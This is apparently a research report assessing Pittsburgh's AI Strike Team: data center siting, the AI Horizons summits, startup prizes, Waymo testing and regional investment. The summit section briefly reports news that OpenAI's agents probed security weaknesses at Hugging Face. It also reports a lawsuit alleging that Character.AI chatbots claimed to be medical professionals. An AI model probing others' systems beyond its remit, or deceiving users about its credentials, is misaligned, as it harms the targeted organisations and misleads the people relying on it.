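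Midland may be slightly further along. Fezzik's other two partners were proposing a data center there, according to CBS News' *Beaver Valley could become center of AI infrastructure for region*. Marquez (2026) reported in *Pittsburgh chases America's next AI data-center hub* that Lew Villotti, who heads Beaver County's economic development corporation, supports the plan because it would reuse industrial land.

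Two years is not long for a project like this, and Aliquippa could still get its data center. But Shippingport, another old industrial site in the same county, overtook it.

### Stargate chose Ohio

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2025) reported that Keith Heyde, OpenAI's infrastructure strategist, spent 5 February 2025 visiting sites in Pennsylvania and said he saw "a lot of great opportunities". The company wanted at least 1 gigawatt of power at each data center. Heyde did not say which officials he had met, and it is unclear whether the AI Strike Team had any part in the visit.

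OpenAI and its partners reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states, according to OpenAI (2025). In September 2025 they named five new sites: two in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin. The Ohio site is in Lordstown, about 70 miles northwest of Pittsburgh.

Lordstown is an awkward result for Pittsburgh because it is nearby and not especially large. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* (2026), which draws on satellite images and company filings, projects that the site will have 214 megawatts of computing power when it opens in early 2027. That is about a fifth of what Heyde had asked for and less than half of the 496 megawatts Cleanview lists for Aliquippa, so size alone doesn't explain why Aliquippa lost.

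Lordstown had a former General Motors plant, now Foxconn's, that will make data center equipment. When the partners announced the site, OpenAI said SoftBank had already broken ground there. A large existing building and a partner ready to start may have mattered more than a list of vacant properties.

Ohio won another, far larger project in August 2026, when OpenAI (2026) agreed to take about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in Pike County, partly on federal land at a former uranium enrichment plant. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, mostly over existing power lines. The rest will need new transmission lines and new power plants, some of them gas-fired. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the project as part of Stargate. Neither the announcement nor the 2025 list includes a site in Pennsylvania, and no later announcement of one was found.

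The Pike County deal also weakens one of Doven's main arguments. She argued that natural gas would let Pennsylvania catch up with states like Ohio and Texas, but both states also produce plenty of gas.

### Cheaper computing and faster permits

"Competitive compute", the plan for cheaper computing, was the most original part of the program. The processing capacity needed to train and run AI models is a major cost for a young company. Being near a data center does not lower that cost, because a startup can rent the same capacity over the internet from anywhere. A discount for local firms would have let the region's startups benefit directly from data centers.

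Doven told the Post-Gazette in April 2025 that the group was drafting the policy with state lawmakers and data center operators, and that no other state was doing anything like it. She would not give details until the policy was final. No bill, program or price list has become public since.

The missing details were the hard part, because someone would have had to pay for the discount. If the state paid, the discount would have been a subsidy that needed the legislature's approval. If the operators paid, they would have needed a reason to sell capacity cheaply to startups when larger customers would pay full price. The state could have demanded the discount in return for tax breaks, but there is no evidence that anyone proposed this.

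State lawmakers have become less supportive of tax breaks for data center developers. Pennsylvania gave data centers a temporary exemption from sales and use taxes in 2021, well before the group existed. In June 2026, Engel reported, the state House passed a bill that would require developers to meet transparency and environmental standards to get the exemption. A day later, it almost unanimously passed another bill that would end the exemption for equipment. In March, the House had passed a bill requiring data centers to cover their own infrastructure costs, according to Marquez. All three bills were stalled in the state Senate that August.

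Permitting is where state policy came closest to what Doven wanted. In February 2026, Governor Shapiro offered faster permits to developers who are transparent, supply their own power, hire local workers and sign agreements to benefit their host communities. His Executive Order 2026-05 has since set state standards for large data centers. Nothing links either step to the AI Strike Team's lobbying, and the permit conditions address the concerns of the developers' critics as much as those of the developers.

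In Washington, Senator McCormick introduced a bill in spring 2026 that would give agencies one year to decide on permits and make it harder to stop approved projects under federal environmental law. He was still promoting it in May (Benavides-Colón, 2026, *McCormick defends Homer City data center project amid environmental concerns*). None of the group's requests appears to have become state or federal law.

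The local rules that helped most came from Shippingport, a borough of about 160 people. Rich Urick, the borough's solicitor, began drafting a data center ordinance in early 2025 because he had seen what was happening in other parts of the country and knew the borough had two power plant sites. The council passed it that March, months before Urick learned that a developer was interested. Litvak and Jad do not mention the AI Strike Team in their account of how he came to write it.

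### What developers are building

Homer City, about 50 miles east of Pittsburgh, is the largest project. Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026) called its power plant the largest gas-fired plant under construction in the country and reported a workforce of more than 2,000 in October. WPXI's *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026) reported that the first two of seven turbines were in place by 19 November.

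The developers took much longer to find a customer than they had hoped. They announced the project in April 2025, and Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Project Could Get First Data Center Tenant by Dec. 31* reported that a tenant might sign by the end of that year. Amazon confirmed its interest only in August 2026, so the plant had no publicly confirmed data center customer for most of its first year of construction. By early October, Amazon had filed a plan for 36 data centers on about 1,100 acres of the site, according to the same outlet's *Amazon Files Plans for 36 Data Centers at Homer City Gas Plant* (2026).

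TECfusions opened the first of the new campuses. Its site near New Kensington, once owned by the aluminum company Alcoa, is already supplying computing power for AI, according to WPXI's *TECfusions data center in New Kensington now up & running*. The trade magazine DCD identified the AI cloud company TensorWave as a major tenant.

In Shippingport, the Frontier Group bought the closed Bruce Mansfield coal plant in 2022 and began marketing the surrounding land. Aligned Data Centers, a Texas company, plans a campus there called Project Phoenix. In February 2026 Aligned had neither bought the land nor found a customer, but on 10 September the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *A massive data center breaks ground near former coal plant campus* (2026) reported that the company was about to start work. WPXI's *Neighbors express concerns as Shippingport leaders move to Phase 2* (2026) reported that borough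 leaders approved the second phase that month. *As residents worry about emissions* (Jad, 2026) reported that the project still needs an air quality permit and that the state held a hearing on the permit on 3 December.

In April, Switch (2026), a Las Vegas company, announced its campus in Big Beaver, also in Beaver County. It listed the crossing of two major fiber-optic routes as an advantage of the location. Villotti opposes a data center on Big Beaver's former motor racing complex because the land is not an old industrial site. This appears to be the Switch project.

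| Project | Developer | Planned size | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homer City, Indiana County | Homer City Redevelopment, with Amazon planning the data centers | 3,200 acres, with a 4.4-gigawatt gas plant | Gas plant under construction; data center plan under county review | Benavides-Colón; Marcellus Drilling News |
| TECfusions, Westmoreland County | TECfusions | 1,395 acres and several gigawatts | Open and partly leased, with expansion planned | WPXI; DCD |
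| Project Phoenix, Beaver County | Aligned Data Centers | 2 gigawatts, at a cost of about $10 billion | First phase under way; air permit pending | Pittsburgh Post-Gazette; WPXI; Jad |
| Big Beaver, Beaver County | Switch | 382 acres | Announced in April | Switch |
| Springdale, Allegheny County | Dynamo DC | Former coal plant site | Land bought; construction possible in 2027 | Engel; Marquez |

None of these accounts credits the AI Strike Team with finding a site, a developer or a tenant. On its own, that omission is weak evidence that the team played no part, because developers rarely thank promoters in their announcements and often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Doven also publicly promoted the Beaver Valley, telling CBS News that it had abandoned steel sites with "ample infrastructure, excess water" and towns looking to reinvent themselves.

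The timing of the projects is more informative. Frontier was selling Shippingport to data center companies before the group existed, and TECfusions had chosen its land by the time the group launched. Homer City's announcement came about two months after the launch, which left the group very little time to influence a $10 billion redevelopment. The group had more time to influence Switch, which announced its plans 15 months into the campaign, but there is no evidence either way.

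### The July 2025 summit

Senator McCormick brought the region its largest burst of publicity. On 15 July 2025 he brought President Trump, Governor Shapiro and dozens of executives to Carnegie Mellon for the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit and announced $90 billion of investment from about 20 companies, according to Axios' *Pittsburgh wants to lead the next economic revolution*.

Most of that money was for other parts of the state. Sen. McCormick's office's *2025 Energy and Innovation Summit Fact Sheet* (2026) lists each pledge and its progress a year later. The biggest is $25 billion from the investment firm Blackstone and its partners for northeastern Pennsylvania. Those based entirely in western Pennsylvania come to about $24 billion, and most of that is not construction spending:

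- $15 billion is what Homer City will pay EQT for natural gas.
- $6 billion is an estimate of the economic impact of Westinghouse's plan to have ten large nuclear reactors under construction by 2030.
- $3.2 billion is for converting the Bruce Mansfield plant to gas.
- Up to $100 million is for GE Vernova's facilities, including its grid equipment plant in Charleroi.

Only the last two, about $3.3 billion together, are clearly for building or expanding something in the region. That sum leaves out western Pennsylvania's share of statewide grid spending and the cost of Homer City's own power plant, so the total benefit should be larger. Still, most of the $90 billion is for projects elsewhere, so it is a poor measure of Pittsburgh's success.

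The fact sheet reports progress on nearly all the pledges. The exception is a $5 billion data center in York County, where the owner has sold the site and the next step is unclear. Aligned's Shippingport campus came after the original pledges. The fact sheet does not mention the AI Strike Team.

Toby Rice, EQT's chief executive, joined the group's board about six months after EQT reached a $15 billion gas deal with Homer City. That deal depended on a data center campus in the region going ahead.

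### The case for building

Supporters point out that the sites of old mills and power plants are often flat, cheap and close to a river, and that many still have the high-voltage connections a data center needs. The leaders of several regional organizations argued in TribLive that these connections greatly shorten approval times. Brian Regli, a consultant to the Springdale project, told Engel that such properties otherwise "don't really have a bright future" and will not clean themselves up.

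Shippingport shows why that appeals to a small town. The borough lost much of its revenue when the coal plant closed in 2019. Tim Goughnour, a resident, told Litvak and Jad that the borough hadn't been able to look after itself properly since.

The building trades want the construction work. Ken Broadbent of Steamfitters Local 449 said no region was better placed than western Pennsylvania to build data centers, according to Marquez. Union representatives and Brian Kennedy of the Pittsburgh Technology Council also spoke in favor of Project Phoenix at the December permit hearing.

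Kennedy is even more interested in the equipment that goes inside data centers. He told Engel that two local manufacturers of electrical components are expanding, with Hitachi spending $70 million in Westmoreland County and Mitsubishi $86 million in Beaver and Allegheny counties. These factories also supply the wider power grid, so their growth does not depend on data centers nearby. That makes them a less risky investment, but also a weak argument for putting a data center in any particular town.

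Sean O'Leary, a researcher at the Ohio River Valley Institute, a think tank, expects "very, very little" of each investment to end up as income for local people. Tax revenue could help the area more. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers, gets more than a third of its general fund revenue from them and has repeatedly cut its property tax rate.

O'Leary expects any such gains in Pennsylvania to stay within the host towns. Sales and use tax, the largest potential source of revenue, goes mostly to the state, and the 2021 exemption waives it for now. He wants towns to bargain harder, but he does not oppose data centers.

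### Gas, bills and water

The strongest environmental objections concern the power plants. The Homer City plant would emit a projected 10.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as two million cars, according to *What Is Happening in Homer City?* (2026) by Concerned Residents of Western PA. The group opposes the project and took the figure from an analysis co-written by the environmental law organization Earthjustice. That analysis also used a federal screening model to estimate that the plant's air pollution would cause 13 to 22 premature deaths a year. Another opponent estimated that supplying the plant would take 250 new gas wells every five years.

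These are opponents' projections, and the health estimates depend on how much the plant runs and how well its pollution controls work. The state permit gives some support to the concern because it allows the plant to emit more than 840 tons of fine particles a year, though actual emissions may be lower. The state approved the permit in November 2025, and legal challenges to it continue.

McCormick replied that much of the anxiety is "uninformed". He compared it to the early campaign against fracking, which breaks up underground rock to release gas, and said most of those warnings had proved untrue. Benavides-Colón followed his remarks with a report that gas drilling in the region had produced more radioactive wastewater than scientists once thought.

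Gas is cleaner per unit of electricity than the coal Homer City used to burn, which is a better defense of the new plant. But the coal plant closed in 2023, so the new plant's emissions will add to what the site produces today. The comparison with coal supports the new plant only if its power replaces coal power elsewhere, and most of that power will go to new data centers.

Electricity bills are a more immediate worry for most households. State Senator Lindsey Williams says speculation about future data centers has already raised them. Marquez noted that residential rates rose 32% nationally between 2014 and 2024, but consumer prices in general rose by about as much, so that figure doesn't show an effect from data centers. The risk is to future bills, because a utility that builds new lines for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers, who could be left paying if the project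 fails. Researchers who study power grids also warned in Fortune (2026) that clusters of large data centers can overwhelm local substations and lines, a particular concern around Pittsburgh because its equipment is aging.

The industry's usual answer is to bring its own power, which Villotti calls his "number one issue" with the big developers. Homer City's chief executive said in May that the plant would send about 1 gigawatt to the public grid, while the figure in McCormick's July fact sheet was up to 800 megawatts. Either amount would help. Switch promises to fund the infrastructure needed to supply its power. But these commitments are voluntary, and the bill that would legally require similar ones is one of those stuck in the Senate. A private gas plant also competes for the fuel that many Pennsylvanians use to heat their homes.

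A developer can advertise servers that use almost no water even if the plant that powers them uses a great deal. Switch says that its closed-loop system recycles water and that cooling the servers consumes none. Homer City's gas plant, however, could take up to 34 million gallons a day from Two Lick Creek and lose as much as 27 million to evaporation, according to the opponents' fact sheet. Those figures are maximums and exclude the data centers. Villotti's tests for a good project include closed-loop cooling and a private power supply, but a town also needs to ask how the power plant will be cooled.

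### "Phantom" projects

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want data centers. Kennedy complains of "phantom data centers", which landowners advertise to attract a developer even though they can't answer residents' questions about the projects. Regli told Engel that there was "more speculation than reality" in the region. Both men think these projects turn the public against serious ones.

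The complaint also applies to the AI Strike Team. Operation Stargate Pittsburgh promoted sites before anyone had agreed to build on them. Aliquippa has been in that position for almost two years, leaving residents to wonder about a project that nobody can yet describe.

Somebody has to market a site before it can have a tenant. About 16 months passed between Homer City's announcement and Amazon's confirmation, and a skeptic could have called its data centers phantoms throughout. But Homer City's backers had applied for permits, hired a contractor and started building a power plant with their own money at risk. A town could reasonably apply the same test to any other proposal, and Aliquippa has not visibly passed it.

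### From steel to AI

Doven often called AI "the new steel". Two researchers who traveled through Pennsylvania to study data centers criticized that comparison in Data & Society's *Data as Destiny in the Steel City*. They described the AI Strike Team's September 2025 summit, which opened with a promotional film that mixed robot dogs with old footage of steelworkers. In her opening speech there, Doven said, "Because the future once happened here, this is our game to win."

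The researchers argue that this story leaves out pollution, the exploitation of workers, and the decades of hardship after the mills closed. They say it turns that hardship into "grit", a selling point for the next industry, when it should be a reason to make amends. It also makes data centers look like the region's destiny, so people who object seem to be standing in the way of history.

This is a fair criticism of how boosters talk. Steel mills employed huge numbers of people, while a finished data center needs a small staff, so the comparison suggests a kind of prosperity that data centers are unlikely to bring. The essay is less useful for judging whether a particular project is a good deal, because it calls the economic promises overstated without comparing them with results. It also says little about residents like Goughnour, who know their town's industrial history well and still want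 the revenue.

Regli, the Springdale consultant, partly agrees with the critics. He told Engel that the anger was less about data centers than "the money behind the data centers", and that residents were right to ask questions and organize.

Opposition to data centers has grown in Pennsylvania. In February 2026, *Sprawling data center campus proposed next to old Bruce Mansfield power plant* (Troy, 2026) reported few signs of opposition in Shippingport. At the December hearing, many speakers opposed the air permit. Quinnipiac polls found that the share of Pennsylvanians who would oppose an AI data center in their own community rose from 68% in February to 74% by the summer. Pittsburgh's mayor, Corey O'Connor, has said he would not support one in the city. The AI Strike Team can hardly be blamed for the change in mood, since New York's governor has also ordered a one-year halt to the largest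 projects in her state. But the team had set out to show that the region was open to data centers, and by the end of its term most Pennsylvanians did not want one nearby.

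## What came of the AI Horizons summits and the startup prizes?

Companies, universities and the state used the three AI Horizons summits to announce several new projects. Most of these would probably have gone ahead without the summits, which provided an audience and a date for the announcements. The startup prizes were worth less than their headline figures because most of the largest prize was credit for Amazon's cloud service.

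### Attendance, price and sponsors

Pittsburgh Business Times' *AI Horizons Pittsburgh Summit draws global experts to Bakery Square* put attendance at the first summit at about 650, while the host's recap, Bakery Square's *'This Is the Place'*, gave "over 400 leaders". Hosts don't usually undercount attendance, so the lower figure may leave out exhibitors, students and staff.

The state counted more than 900 people at the 2025 event, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Positions Pennsylvania as a National Leader in Responsible AI*. That is about 40% more than the higher 2024 figure and more than double the lower one.

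Registration for the 2025 summit cost $595, including meals and receptions, according to AI Horizons (2025). If all 900 people had paid, the organizers would have taken in about $535,000. The real sum was probably much lower, since speakers and sponsors' guests often attend free. It is unclear whether any of the money went to the AI Strike Team.

The third summit took place on 17 and 18 September 2026, according to *Why is an AI Summit Taking Place in Pittsburgh?* (Gratzinger, 2026). Searches found no price, attendance figure or sponsor list for it.

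| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 14 October | 11–12 September | 17–18 September |
| Attendance | About 650, or over 400 | More than 900 | Not found |
| Price | Not found | $595 | Not found |
| Main sponsors | BNY and Google | Not found | Not found |
| Theme | "Human-first AI" | "AI: Deployed", with a focus on physical AI | Trust, risk and regulation |

### Nvidia's agreement with the universities

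Walnut Capital and its AI Avenue working group organized the first summit in less than six months and converted an office floor at Bakery Square to hold it. The main news was an agreement between Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh. The agreement made Pittsburgh Nvidia's first "AI Tech Community", with two joint technology centers at the universities. Nvidia would also work with local startups, including Lovelace AI, through its existing program for young companies.

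Pittwire called the document a "ceremonial memorandum of understanding". Such memorandums usually record the parties' intentions without binding them. Neither university's account of the signing gives a budget or a number of jobs. Pitt officials expected access to Nvidia's technology and hoped to use it in health research.

The parties signed the agreement at the summit, but they must have settled the substance beforehand. Nvidia also had good reasons to work with both universities even without a summit. There is no evidence that the summit gave the partners a useful deadline, though public events can do so.

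The summit may have done more for the future AI Strike Team. Two of the speakers, Shane Shaneman of Nvidia and Andrew Moore of Lovelace AI, were founding members when the group launched about three months later.

Yonatan Bisk, who works on robotics at Carnegie Mellon, had a more modest hope for the event. He wanted a local community that would give his students opportunities and prevent a "brain drain to Silicon Valley", according to the university's *AI Horizons and Beyond*.

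### Physical AI and the announcements of 2025

The second summit focused on putting AI to work, and its most distinctive subject was physical AI. Erie News Now's *Gov. Shapiro Attends Artificial Intelligence Summit in Pittsburgh* described the city as "on a mission to become the world leader" in the field. Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon opened the second day by speaking about the history of robotics. He then joined Skild AI's founders, who showed videos of robots putting away dishes and carrying boxes up stairs.

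Hebert called Skild, the region's most valuable robotics startup, the culmination of very long-term research. By his account, the credit belongs to decades of university work, which began long before anyone campaigned for AI Avenue.

Carnegie Mellon University reported that Doven, in her introduction, called Pittsburgh "the nation's most concentrated AI hub outside of Silicon Valley". Two months earlier, Brookings had placed the region a tier below Philadelphia. Pittsburgh might do better on a measure that adjusts for population, but Doven doesn't seem to have named one.

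Three announcements stood out.

BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, announced on stage that the bank had agreed to spend $10 million over five years on an AI lab at Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. The lab will study governance, trust and accountability in uses of AI where failure would be serious. Its budget of $2 million a year will support useful research but not many jobs.

BNY had been a main sponsor of the 2024 summit, so the event may have strengthened the bank's ties with the university. But BNY has a large local office and could have funded research nearby without a summit, and neither partner is known to have credited the event with the agreement.

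Governor Shapiro announced that any qualified state employee could use ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. He based the decision on a pilot in which, the state said, workers saved an average of 95 minutes a day. At the 2024 summit, ten months into the pilot, he had given the figure as 105 minutes a day for about 150 participants.

Even the lower figure is about a fifth of a normal working day, large enough to deserve an independent check. The governor announced the expansion at the first summit, but the summit did not cause it, because the pilot had already begun.

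Google officially launched an accelerator that offers free AI training and tools to Pennsylvania's small businesses. Shapiro visited it after his panel and met some of the owners. Google was also a main sponsor in 2024 and is Bakery Square's anchor tenant, so the summit did not bring it to the region.

Axios' *More AI investment coming to Pittsburgh* reported that panelists talked a lot about the state's potential and about deals made earlier in the year, but less about new investments. It also reported that investors and startup founders had come looking for deals. Private meetings between them may have been worth more than the announcements, but such meetings leave little public evidence.

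The AI Strike Team seems to have benefited from the summit. Three of its 2026 board members, Hebert, Toby Rice of EQT and Joe Mastrangelo of Eos Energy, had spoken there less than four months before they joined. The group may have invited them to speak because it already hoped to recruit them, but either way the summit helped it build its coalition and show it publicly.

### Shapiro's change of tone

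The mood had changed by September 2026. Crow's *Top AI leaders traded full-blown optimism for apprehension* (2026) reports of the opening day that "Doom was the topic of discussion on more than one occasion." The organizers had expected some of this. More than two weeks earlier, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *'It’s all about the tension'* (2026) had previewed a summit that would explore uncomfortable issues.

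Shapiro gave the keynote on 17 September and called for strict federal rules. He wanted three things from them, according to WPXI's *‘I do have real concerns’* (2026):

- independent, third-party oversight of frontier models, the most capable AI systems
- more transparency about how companies develop them
- safety as the first priority

Shapiro welcomed information from industry leaders but said they should not be the only people guiding regulation. He also wanted the United States to press China for "practical guardrails" (Koscinski and Potter, 2026, *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development*).

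Crow reported two reasons for his position. The first was the growing cybersecurity threat from AI, which Crow linked to news that OpenAI's agents had probed weaknesses at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second was carelessness among companies that care more about "winning the race" than about the consequences. For this reason, Crow linked to coverage of a lawsuit Pennsylvania filed in the spring against the developer of Character.AI, which alleged that the company's chatbots had claimed to be medical professionals.

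Shapiro insisted that he was "not a doomer" and did not think an AI takeover was inevitable. Still, his emphasis had changed a great deal in two years:

- **2024:** He called AI and robotics "the next big thing" and contrasted Pennsylvania with states that approach technology cautiously. His main legal news was a bill against pornographic deepfakes, which he was about to sign.
- **2025:** He called Amazon's $20 billion investment in the state a "generational change" and promoted faster permits. He spoke of safeguards too, but mostly for the state's own use of AI.
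- **2026:** He asked the federal government to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models.

The deepfake bill punished people who misuse AI, while the rules he proposed in 2026 would apply to developers. The two approaches can work together, but experts disagree about which should come first. At the 2024 summit, Zico Kolter, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon and sits on OpenAI's board, said he often favored laws for specific uses, such as health, defense and digital abuse.

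Kolter's approach lets lawmakers write rules for harms they understand, and it spares developers from being responsible for every possible use of a general product. It is weaker against a danger that affects every sector. If a model can help attackers break into computer systems, a health law and a defense law would each address only part of the problem, perhaps only after the damage was done. Oversight of the model itself could catch the problem before release, if the overseers know what to test for.

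Shapiro's turn toward regulation began before the summit. In his February 2026 address to state lawmakers, he asked for tougher scrutiny of dangerous and deceptive AI content, according to *AI champion Josh Shapiro leans on tech industry to bear energy costs* (Behr, 2026). At a later roundtable, he said the state could not "sit back as bad actors exploit our kids", the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania reported.

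Politics may have played a part. Behr described him as a likely presidential contender in 2028, and Koscinski and Potter placed him in a "chorus of Democrats and industry leaders" who wanted federal action. A political motive would not make his argument wrong, and he chose to make it to an industry audience.

### How speakers answered public fear

Crow reported that several panelists told the 2026 audience the public's concerns were "natural". Others talked about earning trust. Euan Guttridge of Waymo said his company wanted to be "the world's most trusted driver" and needed to prove itself to regulators and the public. Doven said that AI was "not going away" and that Pittsburgh had leaders deploying it safely.

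Waymo's answer suits its own business, because regulators and passengers can check a driverless car's crash record. Doven's answer doesn't address Shapiro's main worry, because a Pittsburgh hospital could use AI very carefully and still suffer a cyberattack carried out with a model built elsewhere.

The politicians differed in what they emphasized. On the second day, Senator John Fetterman, appearing by video, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Fetterman compares AI race to Manhattan Project* (2026). The newspaper's later report on the summit, *Will AI save or destroy us?* (2026), described technology leaders shifting "between hope and despair".

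The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Two promising developments amid the anxiety over artificial intelligence* (2026) highlighted two announcements at the summit, apparently about self-driving vehicles and housing. It is too early to judge the results of either.

### The protests outside

Environmental groups protested at Bakery Square in both 2025 and 2026, mainly against the data centers and gas plants that AI requires rather than the robots and medical software on show inside.

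Protect PT and the Breathe Project organized the first protest, on 11 September 2025. They called the interest in AI a "Trojan horse" for more fracking, according to Pittsburgh's Public Source. Another group, Food & Water Watch, criticized Shapiro at the time for promoting AI and encouraging new gas infrastructure.

Speakers inside differed on energy. Dan Sumner, Westinghouse's interim chief executive, argued for nuclear power, which his company sells and which emits no carbon when generated. Theresa Mayer, Carnegie Mellon's vice president for research, wanted clean energy that would not raise costs for consumers.

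Rice argued that gas would help the country compete with China, and he linked the urgency of that contest to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, exactly 24 years earlier. He said winning would be "one of the most heroic things we're going to do." The comparison did not address the concerns of people worried about wells and air pollution near their homes.

The Breathe Project returned in 2026 with another group, Unite Armstrong. Their invitation, *Rally at AI Horizons Summit for a Smarter AI Future in Pittsburgh*, asked the local technology community to "invent better ways" to protect people from air, water and noise pollution. It also called for open decisions about where to build and a say for nearby residents. At the rally, Crow heard the crowd chanting "data centers kill".

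The invitation's demands were moderate enough for a regional coalition to discuss. Searches found no direct reply from the organizers to either protest and no sign that they offered the groups a place on a panel. The closest to a response was Shapiro's earlier offer of faster permits, but its conditions applied only to developers who chose to accept them.

### The first Forge prize

The AI Horizons planning committee opened the first Forge AI Pitch in July 2025, with a $50,000 prize. Public money supported it through the governor's Office of Transformation and Opportunity, the Redevelopment Authority of Allegheny County, and Ben Franklin Technology Partners, a state-backed startup investor.

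Bakery Square's *AI Forge Pitch Challenge* (2025) advertised a $100,000 prize, double the earlier one, for a free public contest among seven startups on 10 September, the evening before the summit. The organizers planned to name the winner two days later.

Entrants needed a product on the market or a pilot under way. The rules also excluded "wrappers", products that add little more than an interface to somebody else's AI model. Both conditions made sense for a contest about putting AI to use.

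According to AI Horizons' *Forge AI Pitch* (2025), companies also had to be headquartered in Pennsylvania already, so the contest could not bring a company into the state. It could help one grow or persuade it to stay, but $100,000 is small compared with the $12 million that Mach9 Robotics had raised before it left for San Francisco.

### The $1.275 million prize

The second contest was national and much more ambitious. The AI Strike Team and Carnegie Mellon's Swartz Center for Entrepreneurship held it on 22 April 2026, when the National Football League's draft brought attention to Pittsburgh. The contest was for companies that used AI in sport, and the organizers initially advertised a $1.275 million "Forge AI Prize".

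Carnegie Mellon University gave the breakdown:

| Part of the prize | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credits for Amazon Web Services | $1,000,000 | 78% |
| Investment capital | $275,000 | 22% |

The credits pay for computing on Amazon's cloud service and cannot be used for salaries or rent. They can save a young AI company a significant amount of money, but only if it would otherwise have bought that much computing. They cost Amazon less than their face value and may turn winners into long-term customers. A company can spend them from anywhere, so they give it no reason to move to Pittsburgh.

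Investment capital is more flexible, but investors normally expect a share of the company in return. Magarac Venture Partners, whose founder helped start the AI Strike Team, provided most of the $275,000, and one of its partners was a judge. The contest was also a way for Magarac to find companies to invest in.

The organizers later raised the pool to $1.75 million, including up to $1 million in credits, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2026). The remaining amount, about $750,000, was nearly three times the original investment capital. The contest attracted interest from outside the region, with nearly 100 qualified companies from more than ten technology hubs applying. Six reached the final.

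It also produced the best evidence that one of these events led to new investment offers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, Dick's Sporting Goods chairman Ed Stack, First Order Fund and UPMC Enterprises made "additional impromptu commitments" beyond the advertised pool. Investors can only make an impromptu offer if they have just met the company or heard its pitch, so the event deserves credit for these. Their significance still depends on the amounts and on whether the investors completed the deals.

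Searches did not establish who won either contest, so it is unclear whether any winner of the national prize set up in Pennsylvania. The organizers gave special consideration to applicants who committed to a "meaningful presence" in the state but did not require entrants to move there. Carnegie Mellon could settle the question by publishing what each winner received, what it promised and how many people it now employs in the state.

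## Did the region gain the companies, jobs and investment it sought?

Venture investment in Pittsburgh reached a record during the AI Strike Team's term, and the driverless taxi company Waymo began testing there. There is little evidence that the group caused these gains, and no sign of anything close to 100,000 new tech jobs.

### Waymo

Waymo is the clearest case in which the AI Strike Team claims to have changed a company's plans. According to Pittsburgh Magazine, Waymo had not intended to test its taxis in the city until 2028. The team found out that the company needed parking, charging, airport access and support from local officials. Pittsburgh supplied all four, and testing began in December 2025. If this account is right, the team's pitch brought Waymo to the city about two years earlier than planned.

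The magazine interviewed Doven but gave no source for the 2028 date. WPXI also credited the group with "successfully pitching" the company. But when Waymo (2025) announced the tests, it mentioned the employees it already had in Pittsburgh and the Carnegie Mellon team that won the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Several members of that team later worked for Waymo. The company did not mention the AI Strike Team or an earlier plan to wait until 2028.

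Waymo's national expansion could explain the timing even without a local pitch. Axios reported in *Waymo eyes driverless taxi rollout in Pittsburgh* (2025) that Pittsburgh was one of 19 cities the company planned to add within a year or two. Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo laying groundwork to bring robotaxis to 4 more cities* that Waymo started manual tests in Baltimore and St. Louis in the same week.

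Waymo was carrying passengers in five cities at the time. By March 2026 it had reached ten and raised $16 billion from Alphabet and other investors, according to Axios' *Waymo expands robotaxi push in Pittsburgh* (2026). A company growing that fast probably moved up its dates for many cities. The group's pitch may still have moved Pittsburgh ahead of other cities, and a Waymo planning document from early 2025 would show whether it did.

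The claim about official support looks doubtful. Councilwoman Erika Strassburger spoke to most members of Pittsburgh City Council on the day of the announcement, and none had heard about the tests beforehand, Axios reported. Waymo said it was still approaching city and state officials. The group may have won support from other officials, but the city's approval mattered less than the list of needs suggests, because the state issues the permits under a 2022 law.

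Pittsburgh had no public Waymo service in mid-September 2026. The cars were driving themselves with a specialist behind the wheel, according to WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026). Waymo hoped to launch a commercial service soon but did not yet have the state's permission to remove the specialist. Euan Guttridge of Waymo said the company first maps an area, which in Pittsburgh is downtown and slightly beyond, then drives many hundreds of thousands of test miles, then admits selected passengers, and finally opens to the public.

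Other cities are further along. Earlier that month, Waymo began opening its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

Self-driving cars were not new to Pittsburgh. PennDOT's *Current Certificate Holders*, the state transportation department's list of approved testers, includes Aurora, Motional, Mapless AI and Carnegie Mellon in the city, all with a driver on board. Uber and Argo AI tested there in the late 2010s, but some of the companies from that period later closed their local operations, so a test program is weak evidence of lasting jobs. Waymo's announcement gave no number for local hiring, and the company is trying to eliminate the need for the specialists who now sit behind the wheel.

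### Hellbender, Eos and Air

In early 2025 Hellbender, which makes smart cameras and other AI hardware, announced that it would move its headquarters to 40,000 square feet at Bakery Square. Axios presented the move as part of the AI Strike Team's push. The company planned to spend $4 million, create more than 100 jobs and eventually employ over 300 people. It is unclear how many people the company has hired since.

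Hellbender came from Harmar Township, a Pittsburgh suburb, so only the new jobs are a gain for the region. Its chief executive, Brian Beyer, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that the company had struggled to find enough workers in Harmar and wanted to make commuting easier. That is a good reason to move into the city even without a regional AI campaign. The announcement came within about three months of the AI Strike Team's launch, and companies often spend longer than that looking for space. The team might have helped with introductions or publicity, but nothing in Beyer's account suggests that it changed his decision.

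Beyer wanted government to provide better public transit, more bike routes and continued federal research funding. Days after Hellbender's announcement, the transit agency proposed major service cuts. A bus route may help a factory that cannot find workers more than a publicity campaign would. Between February and April, the University of Pittsburgh lost $44.7 million in federal research money, and Beyer expected such cuts to reduce the number of university startups. The AI Strike Team could lobby on these matters but controlled none of them.

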